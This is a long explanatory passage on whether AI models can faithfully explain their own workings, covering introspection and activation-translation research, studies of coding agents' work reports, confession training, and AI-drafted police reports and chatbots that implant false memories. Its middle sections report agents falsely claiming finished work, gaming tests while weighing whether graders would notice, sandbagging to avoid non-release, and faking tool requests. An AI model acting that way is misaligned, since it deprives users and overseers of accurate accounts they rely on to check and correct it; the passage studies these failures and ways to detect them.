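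Anthropic reported a different kind of experiment later in 2025. Its researchers found the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, inserted it while a Claude model was processing an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes named the concept but missed most of the insertions. This is better evidence of self-access than the temperature example, because the concept appeared nowhere in the conversation and the model could not have found it by reading the text. However, the researchers inserted an artificial state and asked about it directly. A model that sometimes detects such a state may still be unable to report what led to an ordinary answer.

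### Training models to explain themselves

Models might give more faithful explanations if developers trained them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing research tools to describe what individual patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. A pattern active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for instance, might be described as "city names". The researchers then trained several models to produce such descriptions when given the patterns.

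The table shows how well each model did on patterns that were not in the training data. The second column gives the match with the reference description, out of 100. The last column, for complete internal states, shows how well the description predicted where the model would be active, with 100 being a perfect correlation.

| Model giving the description | Match with the reference | Prediction for complete states |
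|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own patterns better than Qwen3-8B described them, and on complete states it also did much better than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, did just as well, so the advantage seems to depend on how similar two models are and isn't limited to a model describing itself.

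Part of the advantage may also come from a shared internal format. The larger model needed an extra component to convert the patterns into a form it could use. Training this component in advance raised the larger model's match with the reference descriptions from 63.9 to 74.1. Another model with a better way of reading the patterns might narrow the gap further.

Another limit of the design is that the research tools supply the right answers for training, so a model may also learn the tools' mistakes. The models described individual patterns and, in other experiments, how an answer would change if the researchers altered an internal state or removed part of the question. Someone who asks a model why it turned down a loan application wants to know which of many such factors mattered, and these experiments do not show that training would carry over to that kind of question.

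Another problem is that training can change the behaviour that the explanations are supposed to describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Introspective Coupling*, using Qwen3-8B. They asked the model how its answer to a question would change if a hint were removed, and trained it on correct replies about its original behaviour, while using a penalty to keep its answers close to what they had been.

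Training changed some answers anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. In the training data, removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. A model that had only memorised that data would still report this change, even though its own answer no longer depends on the hint.

When old and new behaviour required different replies, the trained model's replies matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements about stories from an online forum, and 63% for refusals of users' requests. The researchers call this match with current behaviour introspective coupling. It disappeared when they removed the penalty and let the model's behaviour change more freely.

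The researchers also copied internal states from one question to another to see whether the model's answers and explanations were connected. Changes that affected the model's answer tended to affect its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This fits the idea that the model had come to use some of the same internal states for answering and explaining.

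This is some of the best evidence that a self-explanation can depend on the process it describes, because the replies followed a change that the training data did not mention. It does not show that the model remembers how it reached an answer. The request for an explanation contains the original question, so the model can work through it again and report what it would do. Guo and colleagues say they do not claim that the model has metacognitive awareness or complete access to its internal computations. They also asked about one named hint at a time, whereas a user who asks an open question usually doesn't know which influence to ask about.

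### Translating internal states into text

Researchers can try to translate a model's internal states directly instead of asking the model to explain itself. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a method for this called a natural language autoencoder, which uses two modified copies of the model. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into a short English description, and the second tries to recreate the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated pattern is close to the original. In three Claude models, the recreated patterns captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, although each autoencoder covered only one of the model's many layers.

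Šekrst and Geld object that a good score shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the pattern, and a false description can contain that too. At a party, someone who asks about "the man with the martini" may get the right man's name even if his glass contains water. Similarly, if the first copy always describes oddly formatted text as "a trick question", the second copy can learn which pattern the phrase stands for and recreate it accurately. The pair will then score well even though the description is wrong.

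The descriptions are in fluent English because both copies learn from summaries written by Claude before the main training, and a penalty then keeps the first copy close to that style. The reward alone would not require the text to be readable. A description's fluency is therefore not evidence that it is accurate.

Anthropic's researchers also checked the descriptions against other evidence. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description and used the second copy to turn that edit into a change in Claude's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired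 translated prompts with untranslated responses.

These checks are better evidence than the score because a false description could easily have failed them, but they don't always settle what a state means. Anthropic has used descriptions to detect whether Claude believes that it is being tested, and found that the descriptions changed as expected when researchers made a prompt more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would have changed in the same way. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but give the model no reason to expect a test.

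The critique shows that the score cannot establish that a description is true, but not how often descriptions are false. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic accepts that individual claims can be wrong. It reads the descriptions for general themes and looks for support from other methods before fully trusting a finding.

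## AI agents that report on work they have done

Researchers can only partly read the internal states that would show how a model reached an answer. It is much easier to find out what a model did when it used tools. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the requests the model writes, such as to open a file or run a test. The program adds each result to the text the model reads, and the model then chooses its next step. After many such steps, the agent writes a report, which may be all the user reads.

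The program can also save every request and result in a log. Like Nixon's tapes, the log records events as they happen and does not depend on the agent's later account. A log can show that a test passed, but not that passing it achieved what the user wanted.

A report can be accurate even if the work failed. *MCAIR* (2026) counts an honest report of failure as faithful and calls a report unfaithful if it presents an unfinished task as finished.

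### A model that claimed to have run code

The best-known early study of such reports is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. It tested o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers gave the model no tools, so any claim to have run code had to be false. They questioned it themselves and also had another language model, playing the user, try to draw out false claims in many more conversations.

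In one conversation, the user asked for a random 512-bit prime, which has about 154 digits. The model gave a number and claimed to have generated and tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error and said the original prime was lost. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on a laptop.

Transluce proposed several causes. Training that rewards correct final answers does little to encourage a model to report that it cannot do something. The model had also learned during training to use tools, and may have continued to act as if it still had them. OpenAI's system also removed the model's reasoning text after each reply, so when the user asked how it had found the number, the model's input contained its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it.

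The missing reasoning can explain why the model could not identify where the number came from, but not why it claimed to have run a program, since it had no way to run one in the conversation. A human programmer could plausibly have made the same claims, so the model may have been imitating what people write about such work. Transluce did not test its explanations by restoring the reasoning or changing the training.

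### False reports of completed work in 2026

Developers now test for this problem and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to summarise a record of coding work that contains failures a user could easily miss, such as tests that did not pass. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to disclose the problems 3.7% of the time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, taken from a later card.

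An independent test gave much worse results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of 100 or more files, such as the code for a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then checked the log, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

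By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). A language model judged what the agents wrote about the unread files in their reports. The table shows the results for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
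| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

An agent's claim to have reviewed everything was therefore weak evidence that it had. Agents made this claim in 409 incomplete reviews. Even if they also made it in all 366 complete ones, it would have been true only 47% of the time. The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

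These rates come from five demanding tasks, which the researchers had shaped partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they do not measure how often agents make false claims in general. They do show that a model that scores well on one test of honesty may not score well on another. In Anthropic's test, the failures are in the text that the model has to summarise, whereas the agent in the file reviews has to notice what is missing from its own log, which may be harder.

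*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) similarly suggests that a model can report accurately on what it did but not on what it left undone. After breaking a rule, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. But when the same Qwen model left a review incomplete, it claimed three quarters of the time that the review was complete. The comparison is rough because there were so few cases.

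False reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between programmers and agents against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the figure may not apply to private companies.

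In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had often done real work. One passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 instead of ten. The set probably leaves out many errors that nobody noticed.

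### Four sources of a false report

An AI agent can give a false report because it has lost the record of what it did, because it filled a gap with a guess, because its training rewarded the appearance of success, or because it is deliberately deceiving the reader. Readers can rarely tell the cause from the wording of the report, but experiments could distinguish between these causes.

| Source | Evidence that would point to it |
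|---|---|
| Lost record | False reports become rarer when researchers give the agent the missing record. |
| Guess | Details change when someone repeats the question, and the agent sometimes reports finished work as unfinished. |
| Rewarded appearance of success | Errors mostly make the work look better, and they become rarer when developers train with graders that check the log. |
| Deliberate deception | The agent's reasoning or internal states contain the correct account, and its report depends on the chance of discovery. |

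A lost record is a plausible explanation for a misleading report when one agent passes work to other agents, called subagents, and receives only their summaries. Smyth and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a further experiment with six models, they either required or prohibited subagents. Among reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% without subagents to 94% with them. But subagents made incomplete reviews less common, so misleading reports fell overall, from 46% to about 30% of all runs.

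Lost records cannot explain all the false claims. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models did not use subagents, so their own working text included the requests they had made.

Some of the errors look more like guesses. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with one faulty step, it sometimes restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked every line. They interpret this as the model describing the proof one would expect instead of the one in the file, much as people remember a toaster as being in the kitchen when they saw it somewhere else. It is also possible that the model failed to carry what it read into its final review.

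If guessing were the main cause of the false reports, agents should also describe some complete reviews as partial. Smyth and colleagues did not count such cases, so we cannot tell from their results whether the errors run mostly in one direction. They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, because claiming to have finished a tedious task takes much less work than finishing it. OpenAI similarly attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but they still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews. Either the training did not carry over to this kind of task, or something else also produces false reports.

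*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of knowing concealment. It studied agents that cheated on programming tasks by satisfying a test that conflicted with the written requirements. Two language models judged the agents' reasoning and reports. In 454 of 467 cases of cheating, both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 163 cases, the agent had considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Both judges found that the agent had at least partly disclosed the conflict in only 259 reports.

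The agents' own reasoning contained the correct account, so a lost record or an innocent guess is a poor explanation for these reports. Some of the omissions could still be habits learned from training rather than attempts to mislead. To tell the two apart, researchers could tell some agents that a reviewer will read the log and others that nobody will, then compare the reports. They could also ask for the same facts in a setting where a false answer brings no advantage. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy in a related way, by testing whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

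### Training a model to confess

One way to get a more honest account is to ask for it separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that it tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A further instruction asks for a confession. The model lists everything the answer should have done, assesses whether it did each thing, and notes any uncertainties.
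3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though these counts were not always right. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

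*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might earn more reward by confessing honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. The trick then earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time. But a model that used a trick can easily show how it did so, and an honest confession earns more if that grader accepts it more than half the time.

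An experiment with sentence lengths supports this argument. OpenAI trained a model with a grader that was bad at counting words, and used the same grader for answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its failures.

OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that it failed to confess was higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations.

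OpenAI found that nearly all of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model failed to detect its own mistake. Confessions are therefore a promising way to catch tricks that a model can recognise in its own work, but much less so for errors caused by lost records or wrong guesses. For example, a model that has wrongly concluded that it checked every line of a proof will probably not confess to skipping any.

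The argument for honesty is also weaker when a model denies doing anything wrong. A grader can easily check an admission that comes with evidence, but checking a denial may require going through all of the original work. A model that learned which denials graders accept could earn a high reward for false ones. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* acknowledges a related limit, that a model may answer honestly about the problems it is asked about without revealing those nobody thought to ask about.

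*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training could, in theory, make a model's normal work worse, because it changes the same parameters the model uses for that work. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in added parameters that developers switch off while the model works. This protects the main model by design, but does not establish whether the reports are accurate.

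Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When models had behaved badly, training made them more likely to say that they had therefore failed to meet a requirement. On one test, however, the confessions seemed to get worse. The models had been told that a high score would prevent their release, and some confessed to submitting wrong answers but did not say they had done so to keep their score down. The researchers call most of these cases borderline, but a reader of these confessions would not have learned the main reason the answers were wrong.

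They also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that looks for signs of certain influences on another model's behaviour. In many cases, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning text. They had expected this because many of the tests involved hints and biases rather than wrongdoing.

An admission can be false too. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, when asked relevant questions, admitted 17.5% to 20% of the time to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. These models had not gone through OpenAI's confession training, so the result doesn't test that method, but it is a reason for caution about admissions in general.

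### Tying each claim to the log

A user doesn't have to trust either a report or a confession if each claim points to the log entry that supports it. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of any test, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. Their case of the misplaced changes could be broken down like this:

| Claim | Log entry | Does the entry support it? |
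|---|---|---|
| The tests pass. | 225 tests passed. | Yes, for the parts tested |
| The changes are uploaded. | The upload succeeded, but to the main project. | Yes, but not to the contributor's copy, where the user needed them |
| The task is done. | No entry shows the changes in the contributor's copy. | No |

A reference to the log helps only if someone reads the entry. Another agent reported "All clean" after a program checked its code for errors. The log line it relied on showed only that the program had checked 236 files and fixed nothing. A later check found an error. If the agent had printed that line beside its claim, the user could have seen that the line did not show the code was free of errors.

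Software can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and compares each one with the log. It flagged 87% of the claims that human annotators had labelled unfaithful and 2% of those labelled faithful, so flags were about 39 times as common among unfaithful claims. In the study of factual questions by Sadi's group, hedges were only about twice as common in models' wrong answers as in their right ones. The two figures come from different tasks, and the detector may share some of the annotators' mistakes, but the difference is very large.

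Agents could also link their claims to evidence as they work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's plan, log and report, and cites systems that attach each claim to the tool result behind it as the agent writes it. This could save a reviewer from searching a long log. Developers would still need to check that the agent doesn't avoid errors by claiming too little. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three would get the same score for the task but different scores for reporting.

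All of this depends on a log that the agent cannot alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool requests in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The program that runs the tools should therefore write the log and store it where the agent cannot access it.

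## AI in the making of witness accounts and police reports

Some police departments now use software that drafts officers' reports from body camera recordings. In December 2025, FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that in one such draft, an officer in Heber City, Utah, turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

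### From a soundtrack to a report

Heber City was trying out two programs, Draft One and Code Four, and FOX 13 did not say which of them wrote the line. Draft One works from the sound alone. Its maker, Axon, is the main American supplier of body cameras. Code Four, from a start-up, uses the video as well. In a program that uses only sound, the error would probably have arisen like this:

1. The camera's microphone picked up the film along with the people in the room.
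2. Speech recognition software turned the sound into a transcript, which included the film's words but did not mark them as coming from a television.
3. A language model turned the transcript into a narrative of the officer's visit and treated the film's plot as part of it.
4. Someone read the draft and noticed the frog.

The second step matters most because a language model that receives only a transcript has to infer from the words which voices come from the television, while a person in the room knows.

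*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested speech recognition on body-camera footage and found that it worked well for routine traffic stops but was less accurate in chaotic scenes, where it often repeated phrases or missed key details. People are also most likely to disagree later about what happened in these scenes. A language model used to clean up the transcript may add new errors if it hasn't been trained for that task, according to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026).

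### One frog or two

The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) tells a similar story with different details. In late October 2025, Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a report from his son-in-law's police department in West Jordan, also in Utah. In that report, an officer turned into a frog and a magic book began granting wishes. Sever attributed this to something like "Harry Potter" being on television. Heber City's own trial began in early November, so the error can't have come from it.

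If both accounts are accurate, there were two incidents. A single incident seems somewhat more likely, because it would be a strange coincidence for software in two Utah departments to produce reports of an officer turning into a frog within a few weeks of each other. A frog also fits *The Princess and the Frog* better than Harry Potter, so Sever may have misremembered the film, and the incident may have been wrongly placed in Heber City as the story was retold. However, Keel described the error as one his own department had learned from.

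Later coverage does not settle the question. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* repeats FOX 13's version, so it adds no independent evidence, just as a witness who copies another adds none. OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* attributes the error to Draft One, but that summary is labeled as AI-generated.

### Errors that look normal

Sever said until he reached the frog, the report read as if an officer had written it. If the television had been showing a crime drama, a line about a gun might have appeared in the report as a statement by someone at the scene, and a reader would have had little reason to question it.

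*Responsible AI in criminal justice* reports that an experimental tool called ADA produced a witness statement describing a woman as being of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. Witness statements often contain such descriptions, so the error would not have stood out. If an honest witness later told a court that the woman was blonde, a lawyer could accuse the witness of changing their story.

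An officer can catch an error like this only by remembering the conversation or checking the recording. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses a transcription tool that Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried on calls and then stopped using. The paper warns that officers are unlikely to fix such mistakes, because they will not remember the whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the audio takes a long time. Accents and crying make mistakes more likely.

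Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, used AI to draft a report after searching for suspects with his dog. He told the Associated Press that the draft was "100% accurate" and "flowed better" than his own writing (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024, *Cops are using AI to write reports*). It included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore did not remember hearing. The detail may well have been right, but he could not have confirmed it from memory. Unless he checked the draft against the recording, his verdict on the whole draft must have rested partly on how good it sounded.

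### Editing a draft instead of recalling first

Report-writing programs differ in how much they rely on the officer's memory. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes three designs. In the first, the officer types in the relevant facts, and in the second, the officer answers the program's questions aloud. Both require the officer to recall the incident before seeing a draft. In the third, the officer only uploads the recording and then edits the program's draft.

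An officer who writes a report from scratch has to search his memory, and readers can partly judge how well he remembers from what he leaves out or hedges. If he starts with a draft, he has to decide instead whether each sentence seems right. Reading the draft also makes its details come to mind more easily later, whether or not he noticed them at the scene. He may then mistake that ease for memory, much as Kelley and Lindsay's participants seem to have mistaken it for knowledge.

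David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record he worried that officers would testify to what an AI-generated draft said instead of what they had observed. He compared the draft to another person's notes, which people tend to absorb into their own memory.

When software drafts a police report from a body-camera recording, the court also loses a way to check the officer's memory. Suppose an officer writes from memory that a driver admitted to drinking, and the recording confirms it. The match is good evidence that he remembers the stop well, because he could easily have got it wrong. If software took the admission from the recording, the report would match however little he remembered, so the match gives the court no reason to trust him about things the camera missed.

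A police report helps a judge determine whether an officer had good enough grounds to detain someone. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the Associated Press that in minor cases it is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees. An officer's grounds may include a gesture or a bulge in a jacket, details that can decide a case but that an audio recording doesn't capture. Some officers who use AI software to draft reports from audio have begun to describe what they see aloud so that the microphone records it. This could give courts a useful account made at the time, but an officer who knows he is dictating his report may also choose his words with that in mind.

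One advantage of drafting reports from recordings is that a good transcript keeps nearly all of what was said in a conversation, while people recall very little of it even a few days later. Josh Weishar, a Heber City sergeant, found the drafts more detailed than what he would have typed, because he would have remembered only the key facts. Andrew Ferguson accepts that reports written by people have flaws too, and considers it an open question which kind is more reliable.

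### What research has found about AI drafts

Departments buy the software mainly to save time. Sever told KPCW, a local radio station that the city helps to fund, that reports now take about ten minutes instead of an hour (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026). He also thinks the drafts are better than what his officers wrote before. But *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a tool that drafted reports from body-camera audio did not change how long reports took to complete. The trial is better evidence than officers' impressions, though newer tools could perform differently.

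*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes another drafting system and reports that 326 police agencies were piloting it, with promising early feedback. Positive feedback from officers is weak evidence of accuracy, since officers may not notice plausible errors. *From Weapons to Events* also mentions two American departments that routinely used a system to analyse body-camera audio without anyone assessing its accuracy. Axon says its own studies of Draft One detected no statistically significant racial difference in completeness, consistency or severity of wording. The company promised a fuller report in April 2024, but the Park Record could not find one. Without the sample sizes, readers can't tell whether the studies would have detected a difference that mattered.

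In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study unrelated to policing, participants looked for problems in AI systems and reported what they found. When a program drafted the reports, participants submitted 150 of 160 without changing a word. The AI-drafted reports were typically 52 words long, compared with 16 for participants working without AI help. One participant admitted spending little time thinking about the content. Some drafts may have needed no changes, and police officers have more reason to be careful because they may have to defend their reports in court. Still, if officers behaved similarly, their signatures would be weak evidence that they had checked the details.

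People may also forget which parts of a text they wrote. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people who had used AI were worse at remembering whether an idea or a piece of text was theirs or the AI's, though they still correctly identified the source of the text 80% to 90% of the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, found no record of which words in an edited Draft One report were the officer's, so only his memory can show this. If a lawyer asks him about a sentence months later, he may give a sincere but wrong answer.

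### Vendors' safeguards

Draft One includes several features that are meant to make officers read the draft:

| Safeguard | What it does | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the text | The officer must fill in or delete requests for details, such as a suspect's appearance. | They do not mark sentences that are complete but wrong. |
| Planted errors | An optional setting adds obvious mistakes that the officer must remove. | An officer can find them without checking plausible details. |
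| Disclosure | The officer declares that he has reviewed the draft and that it matches his recollection. | Departments can reword it or turn it off. |
| Audit trail | The program records who used it, when and with what evidence. | It does not include the original draft. |

Absurd planted errors, such as a talking dog, show whether an officer has read the text, but an officer who removes them might still miss a wrong hair colour. Departments could learn more by planting plausible errors in practice reports and counting how many of those errors officers catch.

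The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered the setting essential during a 90-day trial of Draft One, but decided not to buy the software because it saved less time than hoped with the errors switched on. Heber City left the setting off, and Sever told the Park Record that he had not known about it. He relies on supervisors, who must check each report for accuracy and completeness. A supervisor who was not at the scene would have to watch the footage to find a believable mistake, though not to spot an obvious one like the frog.

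Axon also says it has turned down the model's "creativity dial" to discourage invention. If the dial controls randomness, turning it down should make the drafts vary less. It would not correct an error that comes from the transcript, and could make the model repeat that error in every draft.

Some departments limit what officers may use the software for. When the Associated Press visited in 2024, Oklahoma City allowed it only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette, Indiana, allowed it for any case. Limits like Oklahoma City's reduce the harm an error can do, but officers will have the least reason to recheck the recording when a case seems minor.

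### Laws on disclosure and first drafts

Some American states have begun to regulate these reports. Utah's Senate Bill 180, in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report that generative AI wrote in whole or in part. The officer must also certify that he has checked the report for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, also requires disclosure. Departments there must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

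Disclosing that AI was used to write a report gives a defence lawyer a reason to compare the report with the footage, but doesn't show which sentences to doubt. Disclosure may not help other readers much. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading article affected people's reasoning about as much when they thought AI had written it as when they thought a person had.

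California's rule that police keep the first draft is more useful, because a lawyer can compare it with the final report and see what the officer changed. An Axon manager quoted by EFF said that the company did not store the original draft, so a department using the product as he described it could not have made this comparison. EFF adds that if an officer generates several drafts, nobody can later tell whether the program interpreted the audio differently each time. Such differences would be a useful warning, just as varying answers to the same question can show that a language model is guessing.

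Even a complete set of drafts cannot show what the officer remembered before he read the first one. To preserve a record of that memory, a law would have to require him to give his own account before he reads any draft.

### Suggestion after an event

Psychologists were studying how a later account can change a witness's memory long before language models existed. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* describes the usual experiment:

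1. People watch a crime or a car accident on film or in photographs.
2. They read a description or answer questions that change a detail, for example by calling a stop sign a yield sign.
3. They answer questions about what they originally saw.

Many people then report the changed detail as part of the original scene. Many researchers have reproduced this misinformation effect. The usual explanation is a failure of source monitoring, in which people remember the yield sign but not that they only read about it. Reconsolidation is another possible mechanism. The wording of a question alone can also change what people report. In Loftus and Palmer's study, people gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question said the cars had "hit" or "contacted" each other.

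An AI draft comes at the same point in an officer's day as the description in the second step. Most of its details should be correct, which makes it less harmful on average than the experimenters' version but may also lead the officer to trust the few details that are wrong.

### A chatbot that confirmed false details

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested what happens when a chatbot supplies misleading suggestions. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of a shop robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which implied something false, while the fourth skipped the questions. One false question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

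The second group answered in an online form, and the third answered a chatbot that only asked the questions. The fourth group's chatbot used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. When someone agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. Later, everyone rated statements about the video from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and 194 of them did so again after a week. The table shows how often people accepted the five false details.

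| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of answers. The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of people, but it comes from an average of 1.82 false details out of five per person.

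When tested the same day, participants questioned by the commenting chatbot had over three times as many false memories as those who were not questioned. A week later they had only 1.8 times as many, because the rate among unquestioned participants had nearly doubled while the chatbot group's had barely changed. Perhaps the unquestioned participants picked up the false details from the test itself, which included, for instance, a question about whether one of the robbers had a tattoo.

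On a confidence scale from 0 to 3, the group questioned by the commenting chatbot averaged 1.02 for false memories on the same day, compared with 0.48 for the group that wasn't questioned. After a week, the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. Chan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot made people more confident in their false memories. However, any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so averages below 1 are possible only if people without false memories counted as 0. A group with more false memories would therefore score higher even if its members were no surer of each one. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

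### How far the result applies to ordinary chatbots

This chatbot was built to mislead, with instructions to describe an answer as consistent with the evidence if it matched either the truth or the planted falsehood. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen one. A police officer who said the same thing might have had as much effect, but the experiment had no human interviewer for comparison.

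The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative about ordinary use. Both asked the same questions, and the one that made no comments did not produce significantly more false memories than the online form. The additional false memories therefore seem to have come from the other chatbot's confirmation and added detail, not simply from talking to a machine. Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to plant falsehoods, but many language models tend to agree with users and elaborate on what they say, so they could encourage a witness's wrong guess in much the same way.

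Milne and May, who research police interviewing, wrote in mid-2026 that their ongoing work supports this concern. They report that people recalled less accurately and made more errors after using AI systems that validated and elaborated their accounts. They have not yet published the results, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

Chan's group also ran two follow-ups, which MIT Media Lab summarises. In the first, 180 people read an article and then did nothing more, read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots were honest and others misleading. Misleading chatbots produced more false memories than misleading summaries. According to PsyPost, the misleading versions also made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. PsyPost adds that the researchers tested memory only straight afterwards and that the article had no personal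 importance to the participants.

In the second study, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw them again, in some cases after AI had altered them. People who saw AI-generated videos made from altered pictures had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. Police who show a witness an AI-enhanced image could similarly distort the witness's memory if the enhancement changes or adds details.

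Warning people that a report may contain errors may help them resist those errors. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* had people watch videos of a series of missions and then read a report containing errors. Before the test, some were told that reports can contain mistakes and that they should rely only on what they remembered. They accepted fewer of the false details on a recognition test than the others did. A police department could give officers a similar instruction before they open an AI-generated draft, though it would be little help to an officer who no longer remembers the detail.

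### Using AI to take an early account

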